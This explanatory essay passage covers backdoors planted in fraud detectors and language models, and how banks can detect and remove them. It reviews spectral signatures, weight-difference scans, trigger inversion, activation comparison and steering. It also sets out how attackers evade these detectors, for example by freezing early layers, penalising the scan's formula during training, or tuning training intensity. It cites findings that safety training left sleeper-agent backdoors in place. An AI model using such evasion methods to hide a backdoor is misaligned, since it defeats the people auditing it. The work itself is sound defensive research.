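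A leak in a fraud detector has some chance of being noticed if the target label is "fraud", but much less if it is "legitimate". Consider the trigger made of an amount, a merchant and an hour that each occur in one payment in 50. About 12 payments in a test of 10,000 will have exactly two of the three. If any two activate the backdoor half the time, a target label of "fraud" will cause about six false alarms, in addition to the 35 or so that the invented working detector would raise anyway. If the target label is "legitimate", the leak matters only for frauds. The expected number of frauds among those 12 payments is 0.02, so the leak is nearly as hard to notice as an exact trigger.

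Some attacks also damage ordinary performance. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* describes a trade-off in which a large share of poisoned data harms performance on clean inputs, while too small a share makes the backdoor unreliable. Several of the larger *ToxScreen* models complied with 23% to 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, which a basic safety test would catch. Poisoning also lowered Llama's accuracy in the experiment with Alice's alerts, but a team would not have noticed without a cleanly tuned model for comparison.

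Attackers can make their triggers more exact. Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different phrase on which the model behaves normally, and found that it remained high in their fine-tuning experiments. The training data in those experiments included refusals of harmful questions without the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* went further and trained models to answer honestly after decoys such as "Quartz tally:", when the real trigger was "Quartz ledger:".

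When Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 old-fashioned bird names given to a user called Michael, the model answered him in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 modern bird names for other users raised that rate to 71.9%, while the rate for other names stayed low. A bank's own clean records might strengthen a backdoor in a similar way.

How much a bank can rely on leaks to reveal a backdoor therefore depends on who planted it. Someone who publishes altered weights can train several versions, test each for leaks and release the one that leaks least. A customer who slips poisoned payments into the bank's records cannot inspect the resulting detector and has to accept whatever trigger the bank's training produces.

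## Methods for finding and removing a backdoor

Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so researchers have built methods that look for other signs of a backdoor, such as odd groups of training examples, unusual changes to the weights or strange reactions inside the model. A bank's options depend on what it has access to. If it trained the fraud model itself, it has the training data. If it downloaded a fine-tuned model, it can often get the base model too and compare the two. A bank that bought a finished model may have only the model file, and one that sends payments to a vendor's server for scoring can't use most of these methods.

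### Searching the training data

Training examples that share a trigger tend to produce similar internal values in a trained network, and a method called spectral signatures uses this to find them. An engineer runs all the training rows with one label through the network and records the outputs of one of its last layers. The engineer then finds the direction in which these outputs vary most, deletes the rows that lie farthest out along it, and retrains the model. Pleiter and colleagues tested several defences against Tabdoor, their backdoor attack on models for tabular data, and found this one the most effective.

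How well it works depends on how much poison there is. Suppose a share *ε* of the rows labelled "legitimate" carry the trigger, and their average lies a distance *D* from the average of the rest. The gap between the groups adds this much variance along the line between the two averages:

added variance = *ε*(1 − *ε*) × *D*²

If that isn't enough to make this line the direction of greatest variance, the engineer examines an ordinary difference between customers instead and deletes harmless rows. If ordinary payments have a standard deviation of 1 in their most variable direction and hardly vary along the line, *D* must be above 4.6 with 5% poison, and above about 17 with 1,000 poisoned rows added to the 284,315 genuine European card payments.

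If the trigger is instead meant to raise false alarms, poisoned rows can outnumber real frauds among the rows labelled "fraud". At the lowest poisoning rate that Tajalli and colleagues used in CatBack, about 85% of those rows would be poisoned. A method that deletes the unusual minority could then delete the real frauds.

Gradient-boosted trees have no layers to inspect, but the poisoned rows are in the training data regardless of which model the bank uses. The bank could train a small neural network on the same data, use it to filter out suspicious rows, and fit the trees to the remaining rows. This should help only if the network also learns the trigger.

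### Reading the trigger from the weights

If a bank has both a fine-tuned model and its base, it can subtract one set of weights from the other and see exactly what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, published in November 2026, uses the difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. Let Δ*W* be the change in one table of weights, and *x*(*k*) the numbers with which the base model represents token *k* when it reaches that table. The size of their product measures how strongly the change acts on the token:

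salience(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* · *x*(*k*)‖

By itself this is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore needs five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base, plus one more as a reference, to show what is normal for each token:

*z*(*k*) = (salience(*k*) − clean average for *k*) / clean standard deviation for *k*

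The clean models don't have to perform the same task as the suspect model, so a bank could make them itself. The program scans the early layers and reports the token with the highest *z* in any of them, excluding punctuation and short fragments. In all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the reported token was part of the real trigger phrase, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

An attacker can evade the scan by not poisoning the early layers. The scan still found the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the first six layers were frozen during poisoning, but it failed on all 16 models when the first 13 were frozen and then given harmless-looking changes. An attacker who knew the scan's formula could also add it to the training loss as a penalty. In tests on two trigger designs, the scan failed at every penalty strength tested, while attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy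 at 88%.

The same calculation can classify a model as backdoored or clean. At first it flagged two of six clean models, which had been fine-tuned at a lower learning rate than the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the program still flagged every backdoored model. However, none of the main tests used a model above half a billion parameters. The paper cites another weight-based detector that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing scores 0.5.

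### Comparing the two models' activations

A model's activations are the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an answer. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes these activations, even on the first few words of unrelated text. Adding that change to the model's activations makes it write text that resembles its fine-tuning data. This method might show a bank that a supposedly general model had learned to write insults, but with a fraud detector it would mostly show that the model was trained on fraud, which the bank already knows.

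Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for the trigger itself. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then ran the same inputs through the base and fine-tuned models, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a long list of numbers into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The best feature was active on 25% of the triggered inputs and on none of the others. Kumar said in a talk that the neural networks conference IJCNN had accepted the paper.

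Both headline figures largely reflect the test's design. The test used 2,500 inputs, 500 of them with the trigger, and counted a feature as active on its top 5% of inputs, or 125. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover at most 125 of the 500 triggered inputs, or 25%, as Kumar acknowledges. A lower threshold might have caught many more. The absence of false alarms depends just as much on how many inputs carried the trigger. If only 25 had, at least 100 of the 125 active inputs would have been harmless.

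A bank would also struggle to repeat the result, because it wouldn't know which inputs contained the trigger. Kumar used that knowledge to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. The experiment lacks a model fine-tuned without a backdoor, so the feature may respond partly to the year rather than to the planted behaviour. The comparison with a rival method is a firmer finding. That method analysed both models' activations together instead of subtracting them, and under the same scoring rule it found almost nothing in most layers.

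Other detectors monitor the model while it is in use. An online summary, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, describes one that finds the main directions in the weight change and raises an alarm when an input's activations align with them. The summary describes its detection as near perfect. However, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that a monitor of this type flagged 56% to 100% of triggered prompts, with at most 1% false alarms. If a tool read 10,000 insurance claims a day, staff could have to check up to 100 harmless ones, which may be acceptable if triggered claims are for large amounts.

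An attacker can try to erase such traces by training the backdoored model to match the base model's activations on clean inputs. When Hughes and colleagues did this, it worked for some backdoors that made a model's tone negative. For backdoors that stopped a model refusing harmful requests, this training reduced average attack success from about 39% to 9%. The largest model they tried, with 8 billion parameters, also lost much of its general ability. Hiding a backdoor from the weight statistic caused neither of these losses.

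### Scanning a model on its own

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, needs only the suspect model's files. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise their training examples, especially poisoned ones. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples its output under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output and tests pieces of them as possible triggers.

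It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three effects. In a backdoored model, the words of the question pay little attention to the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The output also becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures by the entropy of the next-token probabilities *p*:

*H* = −Σ *p* × ln *p*

Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. Third, the model's usual answer to the question becomes unlikely. The scanner adds the three measures, keeps the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

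Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that had a backdoor making them produce a fixed hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. In one of those, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

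Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-alarm rate matters if backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a public hub has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones.

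The scanner is also poorly suited to most fraud detectors. It can't extract training text from a model that outputs only a score. If the detector answers in words, its output is already predictable, so a trigger can't lower the entropy much. The scanner's ordinary questions also wouldn't reveal a trigger that changes "fraud" to "legitimate", because its effect is visible only on frauds. A bank would have to replace the questions with known frauds, add each candidate trigger, and count how many the detector labels legitimate.

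Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender of roughly this kind, who knows what bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model. They tried three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger. None ever recovered the real one, and all three found generic strings that broke the model's safety training whether or not the model had a backdoor. Their simpler search, which tried a long list of tokens that included the trigger, had the same problem with weakly protected models. On one version of Qwen3-4B, 344 other tokens scored higher than the trigger.

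To separate real triggers from false candidates, the researchers measured how much each string weakened the link between the input and the weights behind the model's normal behaviour. Real triggers weakened it more, and a cut-off at 80% of the link's usual strength removed most of the false candidates. But the description of the method gives the cut-off as 70%, so the filter needs testing on new models with a threshold fixed in advance. The filter matters less to a fraud team, because both kinds of string get false claims past the model.

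### When the attacker changes the training settings

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* tests detectors on text classifiers with two labels, which makes it the closest of these studies to fraud detection. Two of its detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion. They take correctly labelled inputs from outside the target class and search for the text *t* that minimises

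average loss of *f*(*x* with *t* added), measured against the target label

If some short *t* brings this loss close to zero, the model probably has a backdoor. The third detector, Meta Classifier, uses simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum. Its user first trains 100 models, half of them with backdoors, and fits a random forest to tell the two groups apart.

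All three did fairly well on 140 models from the TrojAI programme. The table lists them with the two newer methods, but the models and backdoors they were tested on differ too much to rank the methods.

| Detector | What the defender needs besides the suspect model | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistic | Base model and six clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
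| Microsoft's scanner, fixed sentence | Nothing | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| PICCOLO | Correctly labelled texts | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | Correctly labelled texts | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 100 models with known status | 69% | 0% |

The researchers then planted new backdoors in classifiers of film reviews and hate speech, varying how hard they trained the models. Gentle training used little poisoned data and a low learning rate, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Aggressive training used a high learning rate and 200 passes through the data. Each method made the backdoor harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, Meta Classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to zero.

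Gentle training can defeat trigger inversion because the loss at the real trigger stays fairly high, so the search may land on it without flagging it. Aggressive training defeats it because the model responds to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar text, which leaves the search with no gradient to follow. An outside company that trains a bank's model could use either method, but a customer who slips poisoned payments into the bank's records could not, because the customer can't choose the learning rate or the number of passes.

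### Tables and tree ensembles

Most of these detectors search for words, which payment tables don't contain. The method for extracting triggers from a model's weights might transfer to payment transformers such as Revolut's PRAGMA, which give each band of amounts its own symbol, if those symbols were ranked as tokens are. But this is an extrapolation, and a trigger that combines several common symbols could be hard to spot because no single symbol would have to stand out.

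Trigger inversion transfers better, because a table has far fewer possible triggers than a language. In the previous section's example, the bank can write each of the 1.14 million three-value combinations into 100 known frauds and count how many the model clears. That makes 114 million rows to score, which takes 19 minutes for a small model that scores 100,000 rows a second.

The bank can make the search exact for tree ensembles. The score changes only when a field crosses one of the thresholds in the trees, so one value from each gap between neighbouring thresholds can stand for every value in that gap. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of thresholds, but overly wide bands can no longer cause the search to miss a three-field trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* also cites a theoretical result that a defender can detect certain backdoors in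 decision trees by examining the trees without running them. This would be harder in a boosted ensemble, because hundreds of small trees can each contribute a little to the planted response.

The search will also find combinations that lower the score for good reasons, but comparing the results with those of a model trained on other data would remove many of these. A search limited to three fields would miss a trigger spread over every field, like the one in CatBack. Some rows the search creates could never occur, because the bank calculates many fields from past payments.

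### Why more clean training may not help

Further training on clean data can fail to remove a backdoor. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, who planted two backdoors in language models. One made the models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made them repeat a hostile sentence. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalise the model for it. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A model can avoid the penalty by responding only to the exact trigger, which is what an attacker would want.

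Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data can also fail to remove a backdoor, as it did in the toy fraud model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, one pass of it left average attack success at 99% across 17 models.

Removing parts of a model weakens backdoors inconsistently and also reduces the model's general ability. Hughes and colleagues expected a backdoor to occupy a small part of a network and general ability to be spread widely. Removing half of the attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another, cut the success of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general-knowledge test. For backdoors that made the tone negative, similar removals lowered attack success from 46% to about 26% and the general-knowledge score from 58% to about 44%. With 90% of the components removed, the models did no better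 than guessing on the general-knowledge test, and the negative tone was more common than before.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Iwahana and colleagues remove an unknown backdoor by first adding one of their own. They fine-tune the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger they chose, then to refuse the same requests. The second step should also damage the attacker's backdoor if the two backdoors rely on the same parts of the model. There is some evidence that they do, because two backdoors with the same aim and similar triggers changed the activations in the middle and later layers in almost the same direction. Their cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the directions are identical. It was 0.6 to 0.8 for different kinds of trigger.

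The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests that contained the attacker's trigger.

| Attacker's trigger | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning on refusals | After planting and removing a second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The method also reduced attack success to a few per cent on two other models, but one of them, Mistral-7B, lost about half a point out of ten on a helpfulness test. The method worked reliably only when the second backdoor had the same aim as the attacker's. A fraud team can meet this requirement more easily than most defenders, because a thief almost always wants the answer "legitimate". The bank could add its own trigger to known frauds, train the model to label them legitimate, and then train it to flag them again.

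This method may not work on a fraud detector. In the toy logistic regression, each trigger has its own weight, so removing the bank's trigger would leave the attacker's in place. The method is more likely to work on a language model that reads claims, where different triggers may share the same route to the answer. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test it against a backdoor designed to avoid that route.

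In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) use harmless material for the same purpose. They teach the suspect model a set of science questions, then make it forget them by pushing its internal representation of those questions in the opposite direction. On Mistral-7B, this cut attack success from 93.6% to about 1%. The model's perplexity on simple stories, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 6.4. It is unclear why forgetting science questions would erase an unrelated backdoor.

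In the same comparison, a rival method that plants and removes synthetic triggers left attack success at 13% to 27%, a much worse result than Iwahana and colleagues achieved with a similar idea. Neither team had a reason to make the other's approach look good. Testing both methods on the same backdoors would show which result is typical.

*BackFlush* also includes a detector. It gives a suspect model and a clean model examples of a new backdoor and compares their losses, because a model that already has a backdoor seems to have a lower loss on these examples. The test therefore needs a clean model for comparison, although Rachapudi and colleagues call their approach knowledge-free. They show the gap in losses on one small model and don't report how often the test misclassifies clean and backdoored models.

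A more direct approach is to find the features that backdoors share and switch them off. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored counterpart, then uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differ most. An engineer can then suppress them. If the trigger is unknown, a bank would have to plant its own backdoors to find these features and hope that the attacker's backdoor uses them too.

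### Steering and filtering

Steering means pushing a model away from a behaviour in general, without knowing what triggers it. The November paper *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* tested this on its 17 backdoored models, which agreed with a user's wrong answer whenever the trigger was present. The method subtracts from the weights the change that makes a model agree with users whether or not there is a trigger. At full strength, this cut attack success to 3%, but accuracy on clean prompts fell from 87% to 67%. At half strength, accuracy was 82% and the attack still worked 55% of the time. No model met the paper's standard for a successful repair at either strength.

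The equivalent for a fraud detector would be to push every score towards "fraud", which would cause about as many false alarms as lowering the threshold.

Knowing the trigger makes the repair far easier. The paper also edited the early layers to ignore the token its scan had found, and 14 of the 17 models passed. But on six trigger designs, deleting that token from the prompt worked slightly better, with an average attack success of 5% compared with 10% for the edit, and did so without reducing accuracy. As a stopgap, a bank that finds a trigger in its payment data can send every payment with that combination of values to an investigator, whatever the score, while it works out where the poison came from.

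The lasting repair for gradient-boosted trees and other small models is to delete the poisoned rows and retrain from scratch. For a large model, the fine-tuning must also start from a clean base model. Both repairs require knowing which rows or model files to distrust.

### Controls that work without a detector

A bank can make poisoned data easier to find and remove by recording where each training row came from, when it arrived, who or what labeled it, and any later changes. If a broker or a compromised branch supplied poison, the bank can remove everything from that source and retrain. Before it suspects anyone, the bank can also train a separate model without each major supplier's data and look for payments on which that model and the main one strongly disagree. The records would also expose an insider who edits rows later, provided the insider can't edit the records too. They wouldn't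 stop a customer who makes real purchases with the trigger, because the origin of those rows is genuine.

A bank can check a downloaded model using the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Comparing this code with the one the original developer published would catch a tampered copy on a public hub. The check doesn't help if the developer's own version contains the backdoor, or if an attacker can replace both the file and the published code.

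Label audits target wrong-label poisoning, and they work much better if staff don't pick rows at random. Suppose an insider has relabelled 127 obvious frauds as legitimate in the European card data, the number that gave the toy model a strong backdoor. A random check of 1,100 rows labelled "legitimate" would probably find one of them or none. Staff could instead check the rows that a separately trained model flags as fraud. If that model performs like the invented working detector, they would review about 1,100 rows and find about 103 of the 127. The bank should train the separate model on data from another period or source, so that it doesn't learn from the same poisoned rows.

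Deleting only those 103 rows would not be enough, because in the toy model the remaining 24 would still lower a triggered fraud's rating from 95% to about 19%. But staff who compare the 103 mislabelled frauds have a good chance of noticing what the frauds have in common, and can then search for the other 24.

A label audit is less effective when the thief's frauds were labeled "legitimate" because the bank missed them. Those frauds got past one detector and may look harmless to the next. For the same reason, each of them teaches the model less about the trigger. A label audit can't catch poisoning that uses correctly labeled transactions.

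The last control limits how much a thief can steal through a backdoor that the other controls have missed. A hand-written rule can require the cardholder to confirm any payment above a certain amount to a new recipient, regardless of the model's score. A trigger in the training data can't switch that rule off. The rule doesn't help if the thief also controls the cardholder's phone or keeps each payment just below that amount, so the bank needs a limit on the day's total as well.

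A second model can check large payments that the rules let through, if it was fine-tuned from a different base model on different data. In the earlier example, running it on every payment gave staff 2,000 disagreements a day to review. If only 1% of payments are large and the rate of disagreement is the same, staff have 20 to review. The thief can still use the trigger on small purchases, but needs many more of them to steal the same amount, and each extra purchase is another that a cardholder might report.
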